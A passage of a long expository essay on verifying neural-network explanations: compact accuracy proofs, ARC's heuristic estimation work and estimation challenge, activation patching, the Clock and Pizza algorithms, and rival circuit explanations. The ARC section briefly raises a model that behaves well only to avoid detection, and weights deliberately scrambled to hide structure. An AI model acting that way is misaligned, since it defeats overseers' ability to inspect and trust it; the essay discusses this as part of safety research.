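The researchers studied the weights and found that the network attends to the largest number and copies it. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 50, 31, 47, the number 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as 47, and the other two get almost none. The output part mostly copies, giving the highest score to whichever number it receives. It fails for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four are that small, which happens in roughly one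 sequence in 8,000. The direct path and the order of the numbers make very little difference.

This account is only approximately true of the weights, so a proof also has to limit how much harm the deviations can do.

### Replacing the runs

The intermediate proof uses a small part of the account. Attention produces a weighted average, so several different small numbers together cannot favour a wrong answer more than the most harmful of them would if it replaced the others. The program can therefore show that the network is right about 12, 50, 31, 47 by checking simpler sequences that keep the maximum and the last number and contain at most one other number, such as 12, 50, 12, 47. This makes the number of cases roughly proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴. The program also assumes the worst order of the numbers instead of trying every order. It counts a sequence as correct only if all the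 simpler versions pass, which lowers the average bound from 99.92% to 95.3%, but the calculation needs about 34 million arithmetic operations instead of about 140 trillion.

More compact proofs need the rest of the account. If every other number is well below the maximum, the program can assume the worst case for those numbers instead of checking their actual values. In the most closely examined network, attending to the maximum usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead. A number just below the maximum can add about 13 points to a wrong answer, but a number three below it can add only about 1. The program therefore requires a gap below the maximum, typically of 1 to 5, and counts a sequence as a failure if any other number falls inside the gap. This rule alone counts about 6.9% of sequences as failures, although the network answers nearly all of them correctly.

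The bound is also looser when the program takes the worst case of each part separately. Suppose one part of the network adds 10 points to the right answer when the maximum is 50 and none when it is 20, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10. Adding the two worst cases gives 0, but that would require the maximum to be 20 and 50 at once. The program can avoid much of this error by moving the typical effect of the maximum from one part to the other before looking for worst cases. This raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

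The table shows averages over 151 networks for K = 4 and another 151 for K = 20. The operation counts are rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Operations, K = 4 | Bound, K = 4 | Operations, K = 20 | Bound, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2¹⁴⁸ | 99.5% (estimated) |
| Check simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Also assume the worst small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |
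| Also reduce attention to its main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2²⁴ | 54.7% |
| Also bound the attention matrices one by one and simplify the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2²⁴ | 32.1% |

Nobody could carry out the brute-force proof for K = 20, so its accuracy figure is an estimate from sampling. According to Gross and colleagues, that proof would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The intermediate proof took less than two minutes.

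The proofs in the last two rows save no computation at this size. If the range of numbers were much larger, they would check the attention part with less computation, but checking the output part would still take just as much, because the researchers found no way to shorten that check.

### Small errors that multiply

The weak bounds in the last row come from the main obstacle the researchers identified. The attention part amounts to a 64-by-64 table that scores every number for each possible last number in the sequence. One pattern, in which the score depends on the number's size and hardly at all on the last number, accounts for nearly everything in the table. It is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The program can calculate this pattern's effect exactly, and then needs only a limit on the effect of the rest.

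When the researchers removed the leading patterns from the network they examined most closely, the remainder was small, with no two scores in the same row differing by more than 1.85. But they found this by multiplying together the four matrices (grids of weights) that produce the table, which a more compact proof has to avoid. A program that examines each matrix separately finds only that they can magnify what passes through them by up to about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. In the worst case, each matrix most magnifies what the one before it magnified most, so the factors multiply to about 30 and the limit on the difference becomes about 43 instead of 1.85. A way of measuring the matrices that takes less computation gives a limit of 2,732. The researchers' best method gives 5.7 if the program multiplies out some of the matrices, and 97 if it multiplies out none.

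Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors". The leftover matrices look like random noise, and noise in one matrix is unlikely to line up with noise in the next. But a proof has to allow for the worst alignment unless it shows why that alignment does not occur. The researchers suspect that in many networks there is no short reason that a person could understand. If they are right, someone could understand all the structure in a network and still be unable to prove anything useful about its accuracy.

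### Short proofs and understanding

The researchers compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the intermediate proof and 100 variants of the more compact ones. They tried them on the 151 networks for K = 4 and on 604 others for K = 5, 10 and 20. They concluded that shorter proofs require and provide more understanding, and that more faithful understanding gives tighter bounds.

The paper measures how much understanding a proof uses by counting the values that the proof leaves unexplained and has to take from the network one by one. Brute force treats the network as a list of 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion values. The intermediate proof leaves about 16,000 unexplained, and the more compact ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Proofs that leave fewer values unexplained tend to be shorter. This is partly by construction, since the measure counts what a proof has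 to check by enumeration, and enumeration makes proofs long.

The particular cases seem more persuasive. The researchers could not shorten the proof for the output part, apparently because they did not understand how its weights copy. Conversely, replacing the direct path's scores with their averages had little effect on the bound, which showed that these scores hardly depend on the last number. The researchers acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

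The evidence about faithfulness comes from differences between the 151 networks. An account that treats the main attention pattern as the only one is more faithful to networks where that pattern is more dominant. Within a given type of proof, the bounds tended to be tighter for those networks. For the type with the clearest trend, dominance accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound. Across types of proof, however, those that use more understanding have weaker bounds, because they are shorter and simplify more. A bound is therefore a fair measure of an explanation only when compared with bounds from proofs of similar length.

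### Why nobody has to trust the explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) explicitly require in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that the checking program's result never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever explanation the program is given. Otherwise the explanation could simply be the claim that the network is always right.

The program uses the explanation to build an idealised network. For each input, it calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others in that network, and the most that differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that lead. If the lead is 5 points and the differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. The number of inputs that pass this check is a lower bound on the number the real network gets right. This bound holds even if the explanation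 describes the wrong mechanism, but it will then usually be weak, because the idealised network will differ so much from the real one that few or no inputs pass.

The guarantee therefore passes the test of the unreliable explainer, since a listener who learns that the explainer was only guessing about the mechanism still has just as much reason to believe the bound. The explanation works as a hint, like being told which ten variables to put in a regression. Finding the gaps below the maximum by the simplest method takes longer than running the network on every input, but the checking program only has to confirm that the gaps it receives are good enough.

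The listener still depends on the programmer, the computer and the mathematical argument about the program. The argument in Gross and colleagues also uses exact numbers, but computers round them. The researchers expect existing methods to close this gap but did not close it themselves. Whether a proof applies to a physical machine is a broader question.

Someone who has a bound of 70% can be nearly certain that the accuracy is at least 70%, but she cannot tell from the bound whether it is 71% or 99%. If she only wants a good estimate for random inputs, running the network on a few thousand of them is a better method. But the proof divides the inputs into groups and gives a guarantee for each, so she can recalculate the bound if she expects some kinds of input to be more common than others.

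Wu and colleagues tried their method on a task that earlier researchers had disagreed about. The network has to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. One earlier explanation, based on families of rearrangements that the network treats alike, gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for all 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained. Their own explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time brute force needed. Their explanation implies that the idealised network is so symmetrical that the program has to run it on only one input.

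For roughly half of the networks, however, Wu and colleagues' own explanation also gave a bound of 0%. When they looked more closely at these networks, they found that many did not fit the explanation, so the failed proofs had revealed a gap in their understanding. But a bound of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation. The earlier account includes true observations about the weights, and Wu and colleagues admit that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a program. A tight bound from a proof that needs much less computation than brute force is better evidence for an explanation, because it is hard to see how the program could have saved so much work if the explanation were badly wrong.

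### Larger networks

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to networks that do clock arithmetic. Earlier researchers had explained most of such a network but left its ReLU layer as a black box. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, this layer approximates an integral by adding up many pieces, and knowing this lets researchers bound the network's error in linear time, so doubling the size of the calculation doubles the work.

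Among complete networks, these researchers obtained useful bounds only for those with a single layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations of networks, but describe scaling the proofs to much larger networks as an open problem.

One obstacle is that people have had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe based on crosscoders, which are tools trained to describe the activity in many layers of a network as combinations of features from one shared list. The recipe calculates, layer by layer, a limit on how far the crosscoder's description can be from the real activity. Each layer can magnify the error it receives and add some of its own. If every layer could double the error, an error in the first layer could be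 about a thousand times larger ten layers later.

The largest network in the main experiments is TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The recipe gives useful bounds for individual layers of one type but not for the whole model, so it cannot yet produce a useful proof about a complete language model, even a very small one.

Researchers working with larger networks prove narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a mechanism found on one input and certifies that it persists when the input changes slightly, in networks up to the size of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) uses automatic solvers to check claims about how a network matches quotation marks and brackets. The solvers could check small networks directly, but at the scale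 of GPT-2, Somani first had to replace some of the network's attention components with short programs, and concluded that "we must build the object we can verify". Such a guarantee applies to the rebuilt network rather than to the original network.

Gross and colleagues suggest another way around compounding errors, which is to assume typical noise rather than the worst possible noise. This would give an estimate instead of a guarantee.

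## Estimating what a network does without running it

Gross and colleagues wanted a guarantee, so their proofs had to allow for small errors reinforcing each other in the worst possible way. ARC gives up the guarantee and presumes that errors with no known connection do not reinforce each other. It aims for estimates at least as accurate as sampling would give with the same amount of computation. An estimate that depends on a presumption is weaker than a proof, and someone who relies on it needs to know the size of that difference.

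### Believing what nobody has proved

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked why mathematicians are confident of many statements that nobody has proved. One reason is that they have checked particular cases. Another is that they have heuristic arguments, calculations that treat the parts of a problem as unrelated unless someone has found a connection between them.

The prime program gives an example. Near a large number N, about one whole number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Of the 60 values of n² + n + 41 for n from 40 to 99, 46 are prime, but only about 7 would be if these values were prime as often as other numbers of their size.

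A gap this large suggests that the calculation left something out. The missing fact is that n² + n + 41 never has a divisor from 2 to 40. Whether a prime p divides n² + n + 41 depends only on the remainder when n is divided by p. If p is below 41, that remainder is below 40, and the formula's values for n from 0 to 39 are all primes of at least 41, so p cannot divide any value of the formula. Only about 15% of whole numbers have no divisor from 2 to 40. These include every prime above 40, so they are prime about 6.7 times as often as whole numbers in general. The corrected prediction is 48 primes, close to the true 46.

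The same calculation suggests that this formula probably yields infinitely many primes, which is still an open question. The chance that a value is prime falls so slowly as n grows that the expected number of primes increases without limit. This is not a proof, because the values might stop being prime for a reason nobody has noticed.

In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied the step that such arguments share, which they called the presumption of independence. For example, one estimates the average of a product XY by multiplying the averages of X and Y, until someone points out a connection between them. A heuristic estimate can therefore change with each new argument, unlike a valid proof, which stays valid whatever people discover later.

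ARC illustrates this with a circuit that takes three random bits and outputs 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true. Each pair is true a quarter of the time, so the presumption of independence gives an average output of 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because x₂ occurs in both pairs and the output is 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. Pointing out the repeated x₂ corrects the estimate without running the circuit.

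Gowers uses the term "no-coincidence principle" for the idea that striking mathematical coincidences have reasons. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an Alignment Research Center post that gives only its author's own views, applies this principle to neural networks. According to the post, a network that behaves very differently from what a good heuristic calculation predicts must have some structure that accounts for the difference.

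### What a mechanistic estimate may not assume

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". According to the same ARC post, its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to parts of a network as well as to the whole. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together on a hundred random inputs, someone making a mechanistic estimate may not conclude from this that they do so in general.

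The post's example is the share of numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 520 of a thousand randomly chosen numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, a sampler estimates the average score at 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can instead presume that the two scores are equally common and that the numbers' scores are independent. The unchecked numbers then have an expected total of 0, so the estimate is 40 divided by about a billion, or about 0.00000004. The mechanistic estimate is better here, since mathematicians have proved that the average tends to 0 as the range grows, though they have not proved that the scores are independent.

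The rule does much worse on the network that returned 1 on a hundred random inputs, because its estimate stays close to 0 (100/2ⁿ for n-bit inputs). ARC accepts this result. If the network does always return 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation of why, and an estimator given that explanation would also return 1.

Mechanistic estimates are most promising for rare events. In another of ARC's examples, a program inspects a network's outputs and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one output in a million, and the network's structure shows that the three conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find a catastrophe by sampling, but only about 3 million to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

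Almost all of this saving comes from the independence, so even a small doubt about it can greatly change the estimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hidden connection makes the other two conditions hold in one of every thousand cases where the first does. The probability of a catastrophe is then about 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻¹¹, which is ten million times the original estimate. Three million runs would almost never reveal the connection. Only someone who has derived the independence from the network's structure, rather than presumed it, can ignore this calculation.

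### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC stated its hopes as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which uses sampling as the standard of comparison. Running a network 1/ε² times on random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance (its average squared distance from its mean). With ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs, and the typical error is a hundredth of the output's standard deviation.

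The principle holds that every network design has an estimator, and that every setting of the weights has an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights. Given the weights, the explanation and any ε, the estimator meets three conditions:

1. It takes no more time than 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
2. Its squared error is no larger than sampling's, on average over randomly chosen questions about the network.
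3. It is mechanistic.

In symbols, let M(c, x) be the network's output, where c is the part of the input that sets the question and x is the rest. Let G(c) be the estimator's answer. The second condition is then

average over c of (G(c) − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(c, x).

The questions are random because, if the estimator had to find only one average, the explanation could just contain the answer. If c is 40 bits long, there are about a trillion possible questions, far too many for the explanation of a network with a million weights to contain all the answers. ARC does not require accuracy on every question, because c could encode a difficult program and the explanation cannot depend on c.

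ARC believes the principle because it thinks a gap between a heuristic prediction and the truth must have a source. Suppose a circuit with a hundred input bits has an average output of 0.49, and a simple calculation predicts 0.50. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. One possible source is that parts of the circuit share inputs, as in the example with x₂, which an explanation can describe. Another is that only ten of the input bits matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then identify those bits, and the estimator can try all the combinations.

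ARC distinguishes mechanistic estimates, which find the reason for a behaviour, from sampling, which only gives evidence that a reason exists. The ten-bit case complicates this distinction, because once the estimator has tried all 1,024 combinations, there is no further reason why 49% of them give 1. The case also explains why ARC claims only to match sampling in general. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator checks half the combinations, assumes an even split for the rest, and does only slightly better than a sampler. ARC expects a much larger advantage in trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

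### Calculating averages layer by layer

ARC's best results so far concern multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks whose neurons compute weighted sums and replace negative ones with zero. The method is cumulant propagation, which uses the statistics of one layer to calculate those of the next. It can be tried by hand on a very small network whose two inputs, a and b, are independent and normally distributed (that is, they follow a bell curve), with mean 0 and variance 1:

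1. Two neurons compute 0.6a + 0.8b and 0.8a − 0.6b. Each sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and the two sums are independent.
2. Each neuron replaces negative values with zero. By a standard formula, its output then has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341.
3. A third neuron computes twice the first output minus the second. Its sum has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 4 × 0.341 + 0.341, or about 1.70.
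4. The third neuron also replaces negative values with zero. If its sum were normally distributed, the mean output would be 0.744.

The true mean is 0.646. The first three steps are exact, and the error comes from treating the third neuron's sum as normally distributed when it is not.

Tracking statistics called cumulants can reduce this error. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants describe how three or more quantities vary together. They are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. Tracking more orders makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up hundreds of values, and such sums are usually close to normal, so a few orders are enough.

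In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) find that if the estimator tracks cumulants up to order K in a network n neurons wide, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. For a fixed number of layers, their best version reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs n²/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n. They proved this for ε² no larger than about 1/n² and for networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The error is an average over random weights, so the proof does not rule out large errors for particular networks.

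Their experiments used the ordinary rule, with networks up to 256 neurons wide. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256, the best versions of their method did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and about 10 to 100 times better with four. ARC reports that in some cases with four hidden layers, the method matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants began to do worse than sampling. ARC measures computation by counting arithmetic operations, and its unoptimised programs often take longer to run than sampling.

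Wu and colleagues also estimated how often an output neuron's value would exceed a high threshold. They allowed their method about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling that many runs will usually produce no examples of an event that happens once in 570,000 runs, so it gives little information about the event's probability. Their method's typical error for such events was under 30%, and it still beat the alternatives they tried until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer.

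### An open competition

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge in May 2026. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average output of each of its 256 final neurons within a fixed computing budget. The program may run the network, but in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The organisers raised the depth from 8 layers to 32 for the first prize round, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

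At that depth, the best methods that entrants had published by August all ran the network. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), found that several teams used the same 66,048 input directions, spread almost as evenly as possible. One team measured about 2.9 times as much error with ordinary random inputs as with these directions. The same team improved on cumulant propagation, but its purely analytic estimates still had about eight times as much error as estimates using these directions. Another participant gave an analytic method the true means and covariances at every layer, which no real entrant could know, and found that it would have come only about fifth.

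Combining analytic calculation with sampling worked better. One of the strongest published entries corrected a sampling estimate with an analytic calculation of the first nine layers, which reduced the error by 17.6%. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry from the next round, which used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. That entry gives three-quarters of the weight to an analytic estimate and the rest to sampling.

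These results come from public leaderboards and from entrants who chose to explain their methods. According to jamesrahenry, after the organisers removed two implausible scores, the remaining leader was still about five times better than the known input designs should allow, and the published methods do not explain how. AIcrowd scheduled the final results, on networks that no entrant had seen, for 1 October 2026.

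jamesrahenry also compared sampling and analytic methods at different sizes. The depth at which sampling overtook analysis rose from about 24 layers at width 64 to more than 48 at width 1,024. His own versions of the two were almost level at the first round's size. The competition therefore fits with ARC's results for wide, shallow networks, but not yet with its expectation that the best methods will avoid sampling. A better mechanistic method may still exist, since a few months of failing to find one is weak evidence against a claim about every possible method.

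### Networks with structure

Trained networks are harder to estimate because training can make a particular high-order cumulant important, and the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) current method keeps only low-order ones. ARC hopes to supply "advice" about which high-order cumulants to track, and to update it at each step of training. In its post, ARC acknowledges that it does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

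Someone could also hide a network's structure deliberately. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing, within any practical amount of time, beyond what running it would reveal. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished weights would not reveal the structure. ARC proposes watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. This might work for a developer, but a person who receives only the finished weights would have no such record. On ARC's account, then, the weights alone may not be enough for a good estimate of the network's behaviour, even though they describe it completely.

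David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubted that anyone could find the right explanations even during training. His main worry in 2025 was about facts that a network has picked up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text usually did, and nothing inside the network explains the pattern further. So ARC would have to accept some regularities without explaining them. But if it accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" as one of these, it would miss a model that behaves well only to avoid detection. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which regularities to accept unexplained.

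Matolcsi also worried that a program searching for the best explanation of a network's behaviour might waste effort. If the network had learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both, the program might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory. He saw no plan for directing the search towards the facts that matter for safety.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept as given only facts about the inputs, which people have to measure. In chess, for example, ARC once considered accepting the value of a queen without explanation. It now hopes to derive how much losing the queen reduces a program's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than one could by playing a set of games. "The model behaves well" would not count as a simple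 fact about the inputs, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

Christiano also thinks ARC no longer needs to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. A single explanation about as long as the network would describe the structure the network acquired in training, and the estimator would work out unstructured details when a question required them. This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line, at least for purely computational systems, but it makes the task larger, as Christiano acknowledges. He thinks finding explanations is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network.

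### Whether the presumption justifies belief

Sampling and cumulant propagation both depend on a random draw. A sampler draws the inputs herself, so with enough samples her estimate of an average is probably close, even if someone designed the network to mislead her, though it can still be far off if a rare event has an enormous effect on the average. The theorem in Wu and colleagues averages over random weights, so it supports a cumulant propagation estimate only if the network's weights were drawn at random. If they were, she has good reason to trust the estimate, because the method is rarely far off for such networks and she has no sign that hers is an exception. Her reason for presuming independence is then a proof that doing so usually causes little error.

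She has no such theorem for a trained network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) claims in its post that when a presumption of independence is false, some further argument would reveal the connection and correct the estimate. But that argument can't help her until someone finds it. For the prime program, the estimates of 7 and 48 primes used the same kind of presumption. The first estimate was badly wrong, and someone corrected it only after noticing that the formula's values have no small divisors.

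The presumption of independence is best treated as a default that gains support when people look hard for connections and fail to find them. Mathematicians have studied prime numbers for centuries, so a heuristic argument about them can justify considerable confidence. Someone who presumes that three features of a new network are independent without looking for connections has much less reason to believe the result.

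If a heuristic method's estimates have usually been accurate for similar networks, that is also a reason to expect its next estimate to be accurate. A logical inductor gives weight to fast methods for much the same reason. This reasoning is an induction from past estimates to new ones, even if the method makes each estimate without induction from past runs.

### Explanations that only an algorithm can use

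Nobody could read the kind of explanation that ARC expects for a large network, so a person would give it to an estimator and get back a number, as with a calculator.

In the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, a bad explanation could weaken the bound but could not make it false. ARC does not require this guarantee. Suppose a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high. A program that monitors the training can record that the average is high, but there is no short way to demonstrate this from the final weights, so the estimator must use the record without checking it. Checking could multiply the estimator's work by roughly the size of the network, which ARC considers impractical. The person's confidence in the estimate would therefore depend on believing that the program that wrote the explanation was reliable.

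She could still be justified in believing the number. Under one version of the matching sampling principle, which covers the training procedure and the program that monitors it, the estimates are as accurate as sampling on average over the random choices made in training. A proof of this for her kind of network would give her a reason she could understand, although it would concern the method's accuracy and not how her network works. An access internalist could accept that the theorem justifies her belief, but would deny that the unread explanation justifies anything for her. The estimator would have used the reason for the network's behaviour in its calculation, but she would know only that the calculation is probably right.

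Without such a theorem, she can test the estimator against sampling. Wu and colleagues could do this because their networks were small enough to run billions of times. Nobody could check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ this way. To rely on it, she would have to assume that an estimator with a good record on common events is also accurate on events too rare to observe.

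## Whether an explanation of a network is the right one

Most explanations of neural networks come with no proof. A researcher who proposes an account of how a network produces some behaviour needs a reason to prefer it to others that predict the same outputs, and that reason usually comes from experiments on the network. Compact proofs don't need such a reason, because their bound on accuracy holds even if the explanation is wrong.

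### Replacing parts of a network

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model will usually continue with "Mary". Suppose a researcher suspects that the name comes from one of the model's attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The usual test is activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the model:

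1. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and records the activations, which are the numbers each component produces.
2. She runs it on a changed sentence, for example one in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John".
3. She runs it on one of the two sentences again, but replaces the suspected head's activation with the one from the other sentence.

If putting in the head's activation from the changed sentence stops the model from answering "Mary" to the original, the head was necessary for that answer. If putting in its activation from the original makes the model answer "Mary" to the changed sentence, the head was sufficient. Researchers use many such tests to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task.

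The result can depend on what the researcher puts in place of the original activation, which may be zero, an average, or the activation from another input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zeros and activations from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. The rest of the network may never normally receive a zero there, so a wrong answer afterwards may show only that the network handles unfamiliar values badly. A researcher can also wrongly conclude that an attention head is unimportant, because other heads sometimes take over its task when it is disabled.

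Each of these runs is a new observation, so the researcher's confidence rarely comes from explanation alone. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call interpretability a strange science because its objects are mathematical, but researchers experiment on them as a biologist would.

Before testing a proposed mechanism, someone has to work out what it implies, and this step does not require running the network. The best-studied example comes from networks that do clock arithmetic.

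### The Clock and the Pizza

On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on this kind of addition represented each number as a point on a circle, and concluded that it added the angles. In this example, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180, which add up to 420. That is a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). It requires the network to multiply coordinates, which its attention heads can do.

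Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with fixed attention, which made multiplying harder. These networks seemed to use a different method, which the researchers named the Pizza algorithm. The network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For example, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 7 and 1, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on.

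If the two numbers are at angles x and y, their midpoint is |cos((x − y)/2)| of the way from the centre of the circle to the edge. This is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but 0 for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is therefore the same as that of 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm should give the right answer a lower score when the numbers are far apart on the circle, while a network that uses the Clock algorithm should not.

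This derivation uses only the explanation. Someone who already believes that a network averages the points, and then follows the trigonometry, is justified in expecting the network to have trouble with opposite numbers before anyone tests them. But she can't be more confident in that prediction than she is that the network averages the points, and that belief rests on experiments.

Zhong and colleagues tested the prediction on clocks with 59 hours. They measured how much the score of the right answer depended on the distance between the two numbers, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher values mean less dependence. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for an ordinary one, as expected from the two algorithms. The fixed-attention network represented the numbers on several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When the researchers kept only one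 circle, the network was right 32.8% of the time and failed completely at particular distances. With three circles, which fail at different distances, it was right 91.4% of the time.

They also compared the network's scores with each algorithm's formula, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had thought only of the Clock algorithm could have taken 75% as fairly good support for it.

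The Clock account of ordinary networks has since been challenged too. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks and one of their Pizza networks. They examined all the neurons in the same circle together rather than one by one. In both networks the inputs to these neurons formed a flat disc, the pattern that averaging produces. They also proved that if each neuron adds a wave that depends on the first number to a wave that depends on the second, the Clock pattern cannot occur, given some conditions on how the waves line up. These conditions nearly always held in the hundreds of trained networks they checked. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds one abstract algorithm in both kinds of network, an approximate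 version of a theorem for recovering a number from its remainders.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, researchers had the wrong account of one of the field's most carefully studied networks, even though that account had passed several tests. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail an explanation should include. Zhong and colleagues' measurements still distinguish the two kinds of network, and there is a reason to treat them differently when predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

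### Counting the explanations that pass

Researchers usually test the one or two explanations they have thought of. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that they could search for nearly all the explanations that would pass. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this from simpler steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

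They searched in two ways, matching the two main strategies in the field. In the first, they tested every possible circuit and kept the 85 that gave the right answer on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that might carry out its steps. To test a group, they replaced its activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms they had listed and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

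When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

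The 85 circuits are less troubling than the 159 matches. If a circuit gives the right answers on its own, its parts are enough to produce them, and a network with spare capacity can contain several such sets of parts. The 159 matches passed intervention tests, but they disagree about which algorithm the network uses or where it carries out the steps.

Tests of this second kind also become easier to pass if researchers allow more complicated ways of matching. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the match can be arbitrarily complicated. Similarly, an elaborate enough codebook can turn any text into any message, but the message then comes from the codebook rather than the text.

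Most researchers therefore allow only linear matches, in which each step of the algorithm corresponds to a weighted sum of activations. This restriction has some support. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores such a step in a non-linear form, although small networks sometimes do. But researchers may have missed non-linear forms because they mostly search for linear ones.

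### How much the rivals matter

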